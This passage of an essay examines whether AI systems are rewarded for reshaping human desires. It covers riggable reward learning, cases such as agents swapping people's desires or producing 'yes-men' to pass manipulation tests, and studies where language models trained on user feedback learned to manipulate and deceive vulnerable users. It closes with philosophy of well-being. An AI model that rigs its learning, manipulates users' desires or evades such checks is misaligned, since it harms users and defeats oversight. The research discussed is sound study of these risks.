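If the child is certain that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing a goal. Asking the mother leads to a reward of 10 and asking the father to a reward of 1, so the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues remark that this isn't really a learning process.

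When the parents answer independently, the child can't make either answer more likely by choosing which parent to ask, since both are equally likely to say banker. But no fact about the world settles which answer is right. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father doctor. A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain that banker is right, but can't tell this world from one where both parents would say banker. If a fact settled the answer, banker would have to be right in both worlds. By the same reasoning about a child who asks the father, doctor would also have to be right in the first world, which is a contradiction.

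Riggable learning can lead an agent to make a choice that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and that asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either reward function. The child still asks her, because becoming a banker then yields 9 points, while asking the father and becoming a doctor yields only 1. Yet both reward functions favour asking the father, which would have allowed the child 10 points instead of 9 by the banker's standard and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's. Carroll and colleagues give an example with much the same structure, in which a person opposes a change both before and after it happens.

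Armstrong and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. For any riggable learning process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the agent's best policy is certain to do worse than some alternative on every one of them. An agent whose learning process is unriggable never chooses such a policy.

### How an unriggable process can still go wrong

A chess example shows why unriggability isn't enough. A coin flip decides which side an agent will play, and the agent is supposed to get 1 point if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards for playing white and playing black, so that it gets the point when its opponent wins instead.

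Each reward function has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent does better to make the swap and ends up trying to lose every game.

Suppose half of a town lives by the harbour and half on the hill, and everybody would rather live where the other half does. An AI could help them swap houses, or it could swap their desires. If it swaps their desires, everybody gets what they want, but a survey would still show exactly half the town wanting to live by the harbour, so a check on averages would miss that the AI had changed what every person wants.

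*Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) discusses the theory alongside a similar one by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. In a comment there, Ryan Carey suggests that unriggable and uninfluenceable processes differ in the way that average and individual effects differ in a medical trial. A drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, though it affects everybody. An unriggable process rules out only the average effect, while an uninfluenceable one rules out the effect in each case.

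The two conditions are still mathematically close. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every complete history, using a set of environments that gives the same probabilities for everything the agent observes. The two processes therefore have the same best policies. The construction adds environments until there are enough facts about the world for the rewards to depend on, and some of these environments may be impossible.

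The facts can be odd. When the parents answer independently, the construction makes the right reward function depend on what both would say:

- if both would say banker, it is 3/2 of the banker function minus 1/2 of the doctor function;
- if both would say doctor, it is 3/2 of the doctor function minus 1/2 of the banker function;
- if they would disagree, it is half of each.

A child who hears "banker" from the mother thinks the father is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". The functions for those two cases average to exactly the banker function, as in the original process. But nobody would say that a child whose parents both recommend banking should give banking one and a half times its usual weight and give success as a doctor a negative weight. The theorem shows that an unriggable agent behaves as if it were learning some fact, but the chess agent also behaves this way and still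 tries to lose.

### The counterfactual repair

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They illustrate the method with a reward that somebody writes down and puts in an envelope. If an agent has to maximise the reward that was in the envelope an hour ago, it can't affect what that reward is. If it has to maximise the reward that will be there in an hour, it can write in one that is easy to maximise. If it has to maximise the reward that would have been there in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, it can still write its own note, but that note is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

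In general, the designers choose a default policy π₀ and define the right reward function in each environment by what the original learning process would have concluded if the agent had followed that policy:

P(R | η, μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

Under this repair, Robbie would try to satisfy the preferences Harriet would have had if Robbie had never spoken to her. The inaction baseline then sets the agent's goal instead of detecting influence, but somebody still has to decide what counts as inaction. The repair also disregards good influence along with bad. If Robbie's honest description of a city gave Harriet a lasting love of its architecture, Robbie would still have to act on the preferences she would have had without hearing it.

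The researchers tested the repair on a small grid, with a version of the career example. The agent can walk to a pile of money, which is worth 10 to a banker, or to a stethoscope, which is worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The money, the stethoscope and the father are each one move away, and the mother is two moves away. The first parent the agent reaches tells it which reward function to use. Until then, it uses an equal mixture of both.

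The standard agent uses this process unchanged. The counterfactual agent uses what the mother would say, because its default policy is to walk straight to her. The researchers also treated the mother's answer as correct when scoring both agents. They trained the agents by Q-learning, in which an agent estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring, and ran each set-up 1,000 times. The agents' best policies earn the following rewards.

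| What the parents will say | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent, by its own score | Standard agent, by the correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both doctor | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| They agree, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, both agents can predict that the mother will say "banker". The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent walks to the mother first, which reduces its reward by 0.4, because its reward function becomes the banker's only once she has said so.

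When both parents will say doctor, the standard agent avoids asking them. Until it asks, it can count half of the banker's reward, so it takes the money and credits itself with 4.9. By the correct reward, it gains nothing and is penalized for moving. A company that suspects its customers are unhappy has a similar reason not to survey them.

In the third row, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. Although the father is no more likely than the mother to say banker, the agent pursues the wrong career when the parents disagree, and its true average falls to 2.45. When the parents always agree, it doesn't matter whom the agent asks, and the two agents do equally well.

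The counterfactual agent's advantage in the third row depends on whose answer counts as correct. If the researchers had chosen the father's answer, the standard agent would have earned its full 5.2 and, by the same arithmetic, the counterfactual agent would have earned 2.25. The repair stops an agent from choosing which authority to follow, but the designers still have to choose the right one.

The designers also have to do this early. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. This is a problem for anyone who hoped that a machine uncertain of its goal would let them postpone these decisions and correct their mistakes later.

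### Engineered fanatics and yes-men

In the post *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong says it isn't fully clear how to define counterfactual preferences, and looks for another way to detect manipulation. He starts from a typical way of writing the goal "satisfy human preferences", in which the AI should maximise any set of values if the human agrees to it.

Many versions of this goal are equivalent as long as the AI can't affect what people value, but not once it can. Suppose the best garden an AI could make scores 8 with people who love gardens, and the best concert hall scores 6 with people who love music. The choice of scale is arbitrary, so the designers could multiply all the music scores by ten, which would give the concert hall 60. An AI that takes people as they are would behave the same way under either scale, making gardens for some and concert halls for others. But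 an AI that can change people would make them all love gardens under the original scores and music under the new ones.

Armstrong calls people whom an AI has changed in this way "engineered fanatics" and suggests a test for this kind of manipulation. If people's final values depend sensitively on the details of the AI's goal, the AI is probably manipulating them. An honest learner should reach much the same conclusion about them under any equivalent version of its goal. Designers could vary the scales in a simulation and see whether the people ended up with different values.

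The test fails because an AI could turn people into yes-men, who agree to whatever it suggests. Yes-men are useful to an AI under many different goals, so it would produce them whatever scales the designers chose. People's final values would then look stable, so the most thorough manipulation would pass as honest learning.

### Could the system have changed the right answer?

Uninfluenceability suggests a more direct test for any system that learns what people want, which is whether the system's own actions could have changed the right answer. Robbie could have changed it if the right answer is whatever Harriet says when he asks her, since he could have talked to her first, but not if it is what she wanted before they spoke. The test applies to the designers' definition of success, which they can examine before the system runs, so nobody has to work out from the household's behaviour whether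 the assistant taught them to like lentils or discovered that they did.

But a system can pass the test and still manipulate people. A reader comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent whose only reward is always how much its human teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change which reward function is right, so its learning is uninfluenceable. It can still increase its reward by injecting the teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

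Muehlhauser and Helm's rewiring machine is the same case, with satisfied desires in place of smiles. On the floating reading, the machine passes the test because its goal stays the same however much the people change. Their desires are part of the world it acts on.

The same behaviour can pass or fail the test depending on how the designers describe it. Armstrong and colleagues show that for every learning process there is a fixed reward function that gives each policy the same value as the process does, and that nobody can tell from this function alone whether the original process was riggable. They therefore present their theory as a way of judging learning processes, not an agent's behaviour. The test rules out reshaping only if somebody has already decided that the right answer is a fact about what people want, and that the machine must not be able to alter that fact.

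Even an AI that learns a fact it cannot influence may learn the wrong one. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives another example, in which an AI meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth, and has to find out whether humans prefer cake or death. If it immediately asks a guard at random and believes the answer, it is learning properly, because it had no power to change what it learns. But half the time it will ask the liar, and give people death when they want cake. It seems more sensible for the AI to work out which guard is honest and ask that one once it is sure. That process is riggable, because an AI that finds death easier to provide could avoid ever becoming sure, or force the honest guard to say "death" first.

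The post argues that observable facts can't establish people's preferences without some further assumption. Russell thinks the assumption can be modest. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he considers the idea that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game but was so irrational that he kept playing excellent moves. This is logically possible, but Russell replies that "preference" would then lose its meaning. He suggests we can assume that people generally make the obvious choice in easy cases, such as taking $1,000 over a lump of coal.

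Watching what somebody chooses may be enough to discover what they want at a particular time. It doesn't help to decide whether to go by their desires before or after they were rewired, because a rewired person who could either lie on the ground or get up would also choose whichever they now wanted.

The fact that a system should learn could be what people wanted when somebody switched it on, what they would have wanted without it, or their extrapolated volition, which is roughly what they would want if they knew more and thought better. These can conflict. Alice told her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, but suppose that without an assistant she would have given up on her diet by spring. When she asks for crisps in April, a system that serves what she wanted at the start should refuse, but one that serves what she would have wanted on her own should hand them over.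 Neither system can change its right answer by influencing Alice, so the test can't distinguish between them.

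## Evidence that AI systems change what people want

The results so far concern what an objective rewards and how designers should define learning, so they are not evidence about what AI systems do to people. To establish that reshaping happens, researchers would have to show that a system's objective rewards changing people, that the system does change them, and that the changes make their desires easier to satisfy.

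Any of these can be true without the others. A system may have the incentive but never find a way to act on it. It may change people as a side effect, like the clickbait recommender that disillusioned its users. It may also make people harder to please, as a wine app would if, after a year of good recommendations, its users no longer enjoyed the bottles they used to buy.

Most studies measure behaviour, such as clicks and ratings, or opinions, such as survey answers about a policy, rather than desires, which are harder to measure. The household that accepted lentils more and more often had changed its behaviour, but its tastes may have stayed the same. Opinions are closer to desires, since a person who supports a policy usually wants the government to adopt it. But people also change their minds about a policy when they learn about its effects, even though they still want the same things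 as before.

### Simulated users

Researchers who simulate users set the users' preferences, so they can check whether those preferences have changed. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) simulates users of a simple media recommender. The paper uses a causal diagram to trace how a recommender could exploit its influence over users, which it calls user tampering. It shows that a standard Q-learning algorithm can learn to tamper with simulated users by making recommendations that shift their preferences about content.

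The algorithm needed no special design to find this strategy. But the simulated users could change only because the researchers had made them changeable. The simulation is therefore evidence about the incentive, and about how readily ordinary training finds it, but not about how far real people would move. (Another recommender simulation estimates such shifts in order to penalise them.)

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the same problem in language models. When they trained models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up, the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

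This makes the behaviour hard to catch. If a company with such a model reviewed 50 randomly chosen conversations, each with a different user, there would be a 36% chance that none involved a vulnerable user.

Williams and Carroll measured the models' behavior, but did not measure whether anyone's desires changed. Their experiment shows that training on approval can reward a model for influencing the user instead of doing the task, and changing the user's desires is only one way to influence them.

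In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Another language model played the audience, using 20 personas. Each audience member chose between two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and training reinforced the message that the majority preferred. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

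The trained models generally won more often. In nine out of ten comparisons they also produced more of some kind of harmful content, such as misrepresentation or disinformation, despite instructions to stay truthful. The largest figure in the paper's summary is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which reflects an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts under one training method. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same method.

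El and Zou also tried Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Dishonesty can't explain most of that advantage, because the trained model misrepresented the product in only 2.6% of its pitches, up from 2.3% before training.

Nobody's desires changed in this study. The simulated customers had fixed personas and judged each pair of messages separately, so a model couldn't gain by changing what a customer wanted next. The results are only loosely relevant to the incentive to change desires. They show that training for an audience's approval can favour messages the audience might reject if it knew more.

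### User signals in a commercial product

Companies can test AI systems on real users instead of simulated ones. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the language models behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to increase engagement. Meta measured both the breadth of engagement, meaning how regularly people engaged during a test, and its depth, meaning how much people engaged if they did so at all. In week-long randomised tests, seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

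The team also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as whether somebody would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs up. They concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

- Users often gave no thumbs up to a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions.
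- They typically gave it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor encouraged flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between, say, romantic role-play and image requests, so the predictor could do well by recognising the type of conversation without judging the reply.
- The predictor relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

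These are all reasons why a reaction is a poor measure of a reply's quality, and none concerns the possibility that the system might change its users. Meta still used the predictions to help rank candidate replies for its training data and judged each new version by engagement.

A reward model trained on user traffic scored one version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, yet depth of engagement was 2.9% lower in the live test. The team afterwards kept this rate below 65%. That limit protects the company against mistaking a high predicted score for real engagement, but it would not stop a version that raised real engagement by changing what users want.

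The reinforcement learning was myopic, since it improved one reply at a time and treated the earlier conversation as fixed. But each version learned from people's conversations with earlier versions, and Meta then tested it on a week of behaviour. As with YouTube's predictions of session length, the whole cycle may favour longer-term effects than any single step is optimised for. The rise in engagement is ambiguous in the same way as the household's acceptance of lentils, since people may have come to want more of the characters.

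### Changing opinions

Real people turn out to be hard to change covertly. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the features of a commercial one and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks.

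In one group, the chatbot was instructed to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without these instructions, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues converted these effects into changes in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, which came to 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation. The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), although the covert effect was just detectable on the full three-question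 scale.

Part of the explanation is that 40% of the covert group never encountered the argument. But the estimated effect on people who encountered it because of the instructions was still only about 0.07 standard deviations, and people whose conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded. The covert chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, which gave it an advantage. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, the effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations initially to 0.101 three weeks later.

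Participants in the covert group were 0.13 standard deviations more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 standard deviations less inclined to keep using it. For a company that profits from use, this would be a drawback of the influence.

The experiment measured opinions and showed that a chatbot can change them. It isn't evidence of an incentive to do so, because the researchers told the chatbot what to argue. It also suggests, incidentally, that persuasion can move people's desires closer to the world as it is or further from it. The United States has no national basic income, so a chatbot that talks a supporter out of wanting one removes an unsatisfied desire, while a chatbot that wins over an opponent creates such a desire.

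The open conversation moved supporters by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22, so it had more effect in the direction of contentment. The covert chatbot moved opponents more than supporters (0.057 compared with 0.022), probably because arguments for the policy were easier to work into a conversation. The two systems did not consistently move people towards satisfied desires, but neither was rewarded for doing so.

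Persuasive ability doesn't seem to limit how far AI can change what people want. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. AI was also nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. But these conversations were set up for persuasion, and donations are evidence of behaviour rather than of changed desires. A donor may already have wanted to help children and needed only a reason to do it that day.

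A recommender can change people's opinions without making arguments. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned users of the social network X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed it. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, it made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime. This result is based on only about 1,200 people, because most participants were already using the algorithmic feed.

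Switching off the algorithmic feed had no detectable effect on the political attitudes of users who were already on it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts that people follow. Users who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would still see in a chronological feed. Following an account is behaviour, but it also expresses a wish about what to see in future, so it is arguably better evidence of a changed desire than a survey answer about the war in Ukraine. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in unmeasured ways, which could explain why attitudes changed detectably only when the algorithm was switched on.

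The algorithmic feed showed people posts with several times as many likes, and engagement with X rose by 0.14 standard deviations among people who started using it. These results are consistent with both an algorithm that benefited from changing its users and one that simply promoted popular posts and changed people's politics as a side effect. The experiment doesn't show that the new opinions made anyone easier to satisfy. It found no significant effect on wellbeing or on which party people identified with.

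### Wanting more and liking less

The study that comes closest to measuring a change of desire is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether AI companionship can separate wanting from liking. Psychologists use "wanting" to mean being motivated to seek something and "liking" to mean enjoying it when it comes. The two usually go together, but they can separate, most severely in addiction.

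The researchers adjusted the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-70B to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The more relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

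After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. But people with the relationship-seeking versions reported an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access.

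At the end, these participants also expressed a 5.8-point stronger desire for future AI companionship, after adjusting for their answers before the study. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is good evidence that the AI changed what people said they wanted. A separate group who had only one conversation showed no such effect a month later.

Kirk and colleagues also classified individual participants, 23% as wanting the AI more while liking it less and 45% as both wanting and liking it more. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would end up wanting it more and liking it less. The figure was one in 11 if the conversations were also about emotional matters instead of politics. They measured wanting by sadness at the end of a conversation, which is imperfect because people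 can be sad that something has ended without wanting more of it.

A person who wants an AI companion can have one at any hour, so objective satisfaction of the new desire is almost guaranteed, but felt satisfaction is not. The participants enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less over time and felt less understood by them, and a month of use brought no detectable benefit to emotional or social health. This change in the participants would raise the score of a system measured by how often people return, but not of one measured by how much they enjoy each conversation.

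The researchers chose how relationship-seeking each version was, so the trial doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a system, but they offer some indirect evidence that it might. They rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. They also note that developers typically train on preferences collected in single interactions, which is when this behaviour is most appealing. Training on these short-term preferences would reward behaviour whose appeal later fades, as in Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example.

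### What users approve of at the time

For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and other institutions used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They counted value judgements as at risk when users handed moral questions over to the AI, because the AI's values could then override their own.

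Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in some areas, at about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The classifier's rating was within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but this is a fairly loose test because the scale has only four levels.

The researchers also looked for evidence that distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They detected no distorted value judgements, but this is weak evidence that there were none. People whose values had changed might not complain, since they would regret the change only if they still held some of their old values.

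In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs up more often than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will favour and supplies the reward in training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower the user.

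These results are mainly evidence about the incentive that training creates. If developers train on approval given at the time, they may reward replies that take decisions away from people. Some users who had sent messages written by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs up given before the regret would still count in favour of the reply. But the ratings don't show that Claude changed anybody's desires. Sharma and colleagues point out that people may simply like to defer, and that those who do may also rate more generously.

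### How to test for a shift towards easy desires

None of these experiments was designed to test whether a system moves people towards desires it can satisfy more easily. Such a test would need to record people's desires before and after they use the system, without relying on the system's own score. It would also need to vary which desires are easy for the system to satisfy.

The meal-planning assistant would be a suitable case because the stakes are low and tastes can change within months. Suppose the assistant is scored on households' ratings of their meals. Researchers randomly give each household's assistant access to either excellent lentil dishes and mediocre fish, or the reverse. Before the experiment, and again a few weeks after it ends, someone unconnected with the assistant lets the household choose between standard lentil and fish dishes, and asks separately how much they want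 each dish and how much they like it.

Suppose households with the good lentils raise their rating of the standard lentil dish from 4 to 6 out of 10, while the others raise theirs from 4 to 4.5. The 1.5-point difference is a shift towards what the assistant could easily satisfy. A general appeal of lentils can't explain it, because a coin toss decided which households got the good ones.

This still wouldn't establish reshaping, because any sensible assistant would serve more of the good dishes, and people often grow fond of what they eat regularly. The researchers would also need to assign households at random to one of two assistants, one trained to maximise the total of six months' ratings and the other to maximise the rating of the next meal. Both could change people's tastes, but only the long-horizon assistant could learn to serve a dish that gets a poor rating today because it creates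 a taste that raises later ratings. If tastes shifted further with that assistant, part of the shift would be due to the reward for changing people. The researchers would have to finish training both assistants before the experiment, since repeated retraining could lengthen the short horizon.

The number of households needed depends on the size of the effect. A simple comparison would need about 13,600 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the covert one in Velez and colleagues' experiment, but only about 120 for an effect as large as that of the open conversation. Adjusting for the tastes recorded at the start would reduce both numbers. Large companies already run randomised tests on this scale, but Meta's tests of its AI characters lasted a week and measured how much people used the characters. A change in what people want could take much longer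 to appear, and the same increase in use could occur without such a change.

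## Whether a person given new and satisfied desires is better off

Suppose a trial showed that the meal-planning assistant had given its households a lasting taste for lentils because lentils were the best thing it had to offer. The households now want lentils and get excellent ones. It isn't obvious that the assistant has harmed them, and it may have made them better off. Philosophers of well-being, who study what makes a life go well for the person living it, have argued over cases like this for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

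The argument that the changed person is better off has two premises:

1. A life goes well for a person to the degree that their desires are satisfied.
2. After the change, the person's desires are satisfied to a greater degree than they would have been without it.

It follows that the change makes the person better off. To consider the argument in its strongest form, suppose that the person is genuinely attracted to the new things, has no false beliefs about them, will keep wanting them, and felt no distress while changing.

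The new desires can't be discounted just because an AI caused them. Every desire has causes outside the person who has it, so that standard would rule out almost everything that people want. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) that our innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn to want everything else by seeing other people enjoy it.

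A narrower rule would disqualify only desires with the wrong kind of cause, such as hypnosis. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, gives a reason to doubt this rule too. Suppose somebody hypnotises a woman into wanting to own a copy of *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis may have done her no good, but now that she wants the book, it seems hard to deny that owning it would be good for her, or that a friend who bought her a copy would be doing her a kindness. The rule implies that the book is worth nothing to her, because hypnosis caused her desire for it.

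Some philosophers reject the first premise. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), contrasts desire theories with hedonism, on which the best life is the happiest one, and with objective list theories, on which some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of things that might be bad for us include being deceived, being manipulated and losing our liberty. If manipulation is on the list, a manipulated person is worse off in that respect, however satisfied they are. They could still be better off overall if the change brought them friendship or knowledge, which might also be on the list as goods. A hedonist would welcome the change if it made the person happier.

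Some reasons to doubt the first premise have nothing to do with machines. Parfit borrows John Rawls's example of a man who most wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, though he knows he could do important work in applied mathematics. A desire theorist has to accept that counting grass could be the better life for him. Many people find that hard to believe, but many also doubt that something could be good for a person it would not appeal to under any conditions. The rest of the argument matters most to people who accept some form of the desire theory, and they disagree about which desires to count and how to add them up.

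### Parfit's drug

Parfit imagines telling you that he is about to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself, but the desire becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit will give you ample supplies, so you can always satisfy it at once. You will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

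You would probably rather not become an addict, and would keep regretting it afterwards. But this preference might be fairly weak, because the addiction causes you little trouble beyond having to carry the drug around.

A summative theory adds up all of a person's desires about their own life or state of mind, counting each satisfied desire as positive and each frustrated one as negative, in proportion to its strength. A global theory counts only preferences about one's whole life, or about a part of it considered as a whole. Suppose the morning craving has a strength of 10 and the preference not to be an addict has a strength of 3. Counting each once a day and leaving out everything that stays the same gives these daily totals.

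| Desire (invented strengths) | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Craving for the morning injection | none | +10 |
| Preference not to be an addict | +3 | −3 |
| Summative total | +3 | +7 |
| Global total | +3 | −3 |

In Parfit's example, he gets you addicted to a drug and then supplies it every day. On the summative theory, which adds up the satisfaction of individual desires, he benefits you by 4 points a day, or 1,460 a year. Parfit finds this implausible, and most people seem to agree. On the global theory he harms you, because the craving isn't a preference about your life as a whole.

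Parfit shows that revising the summative theory to ignore desires that the person would prefer not to have gives the wrong result for pain. Somebody in agony has an intense desire not to be in that state, and would also prefer not to have the desire, since without it the state wouldn't be painful. Under the revised theory, their desire for the pain to stop wouldn't count, so agony couldn't be bad for them.

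Heathwood offers a different repair by distinguishing between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. If the addict reaches for the syringe without finding anything appealing in it, the craving may not be the kind of desire whose satisfaction makes someone better off. That would resolve the drug case, but not the case of a machine that makes people genuinely attracted to lying on the ground.

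Parfit has a second argument against adding up satisfied desires. He compares fifty years of extremely good life with an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If the good life scores 100 a year, it totals 5,000. A life that scores 1 a year exceeds that total after 5,000 years, so on a summative theory the longer life is better. By the same arithmetic, people would be better off with a machine that gave them one small desire and satisfied it enough times.

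Global theories seem to avoid this problem, but only partly. In the drug case, you prefer not to be an addict, and the injection doesn't change that preference. A more thorough drug would change it too, so that on reflection you were glad to be living an addict's life. Your global preferences would then depend on whether you took the drug, and a global theory needs some way to decide between them.

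Parfit considers this problem in a milder case. He can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he will be glad of whichever he chooses. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed at home, he thinks that staying at home gives him the better evening. By this rule, the better life is the one that a person would prefer more strongly while living it. If people would prefer their ordinary lives with a strength of 5 but, once rewired, would prefer their rewired lives with a strength of 9, the rewired lives count as better. A global theory would therefore favour the rewiring too, provided that the machine changed people's opinions of their lives thoroughly enough, as well as their tastes.

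### Whether meeting a created desire adds anything

Zinke tests the summative theory with an extreme case, a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied desires and then gives them the strongest possible desire for everything that is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, they passionately want it to be even. On a summative theory that accepts such desires, nobody could be better off than a person plugged into this machine. Parfit would exclude the desire about the fish because it isn't about the person's own life, but the machine could just as well make people want their own lives to be exactly as they are. *Trivially Satisfied Desires* (Hemmerich 2023) treats such easily met desires as a general problem for desire theories, which need some rule for combining desires into an overall assessment of a life.

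People might object to either of the two things the machine does. One is creating desires that the world already satisfies. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that this does no good, because having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having it. In an example that Dietz quotes, somebody paints a tree beside the Sydney Opera House red, and Kate takes a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Fehige doubts that this does her a favour.

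He calls his view antifrustrationism because it holds that only frustrated desires affect how well a life goes, and that they always make it worse. Peter Singer, whom Dietz also quotes, compares it to a ledger. Creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit, and satisfying the preference cancels the debit without adding a credit. This explains why the woman who already wants *The Song of Roland* is better off with the book, although hypnotising her to want it and then giving it to her leaves her no better off. It also gives the expected answer about Parfit's drug. Each morning's injection cancels the debit created by the craving, but the debit for the frustrated wish not to be an addict remains.

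Dietz calls people "proactive" if they think that acquiring a new satisfied desire directly benefits a person, and "reactive" if they think we can benefit a person only by satisfying desires they already have. The distinction comes from the philosopher Brian Barry's 1989 reply to Rawls. Rawls had objected that anyone who measures a good life by satisfaction must be ready to give up their loyalties and attachments whenever different ones would satisfy them more. Barry answered that this follows only if the aim is to have as many satisfied desires as possible. Someone can instead hold that it is good to satisfy the wants they actually have.

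Zinke's machine also deletes desires that the world doesn't satisfy, and these positions differ on whether this makes a person better off. Suppose somebody has ten equally strong desires, six of which are satisfied. The table shows scores for four things an AI could do, with each desire worth 1 point.

| What the AI does | Satisfied minus frustrated | Share satisfied | Frustrated desires only | Original desires only |
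|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves everything alone | 2 | 60% | −4 | 2 |
| Satisfies the other four | 10 | 100% | 0 | 10 |
| Deletes the other four | 6 | 100% | 0 | 2 |
| Replaces the other four with four satisfied ones | 10 | 100% | 0 | 2 |

The first column adds up satisfied desires, so replacing a person's desires with satisfied ones is as good as satisfying the originals, and would be better if the replacements were stronger. The second column uses the proportion of desires satisfied. Philosophy Now's *Preference Satisfaction and the Good* describes a rural gardener who has few preferences and satisfies most of them, and an urban professional who satisfies many more but a smaller share, and criticizes the theory for not specifying which is better off. If the share is what matters, an AI can get a perfect score by removing every desire it can't satisfy.

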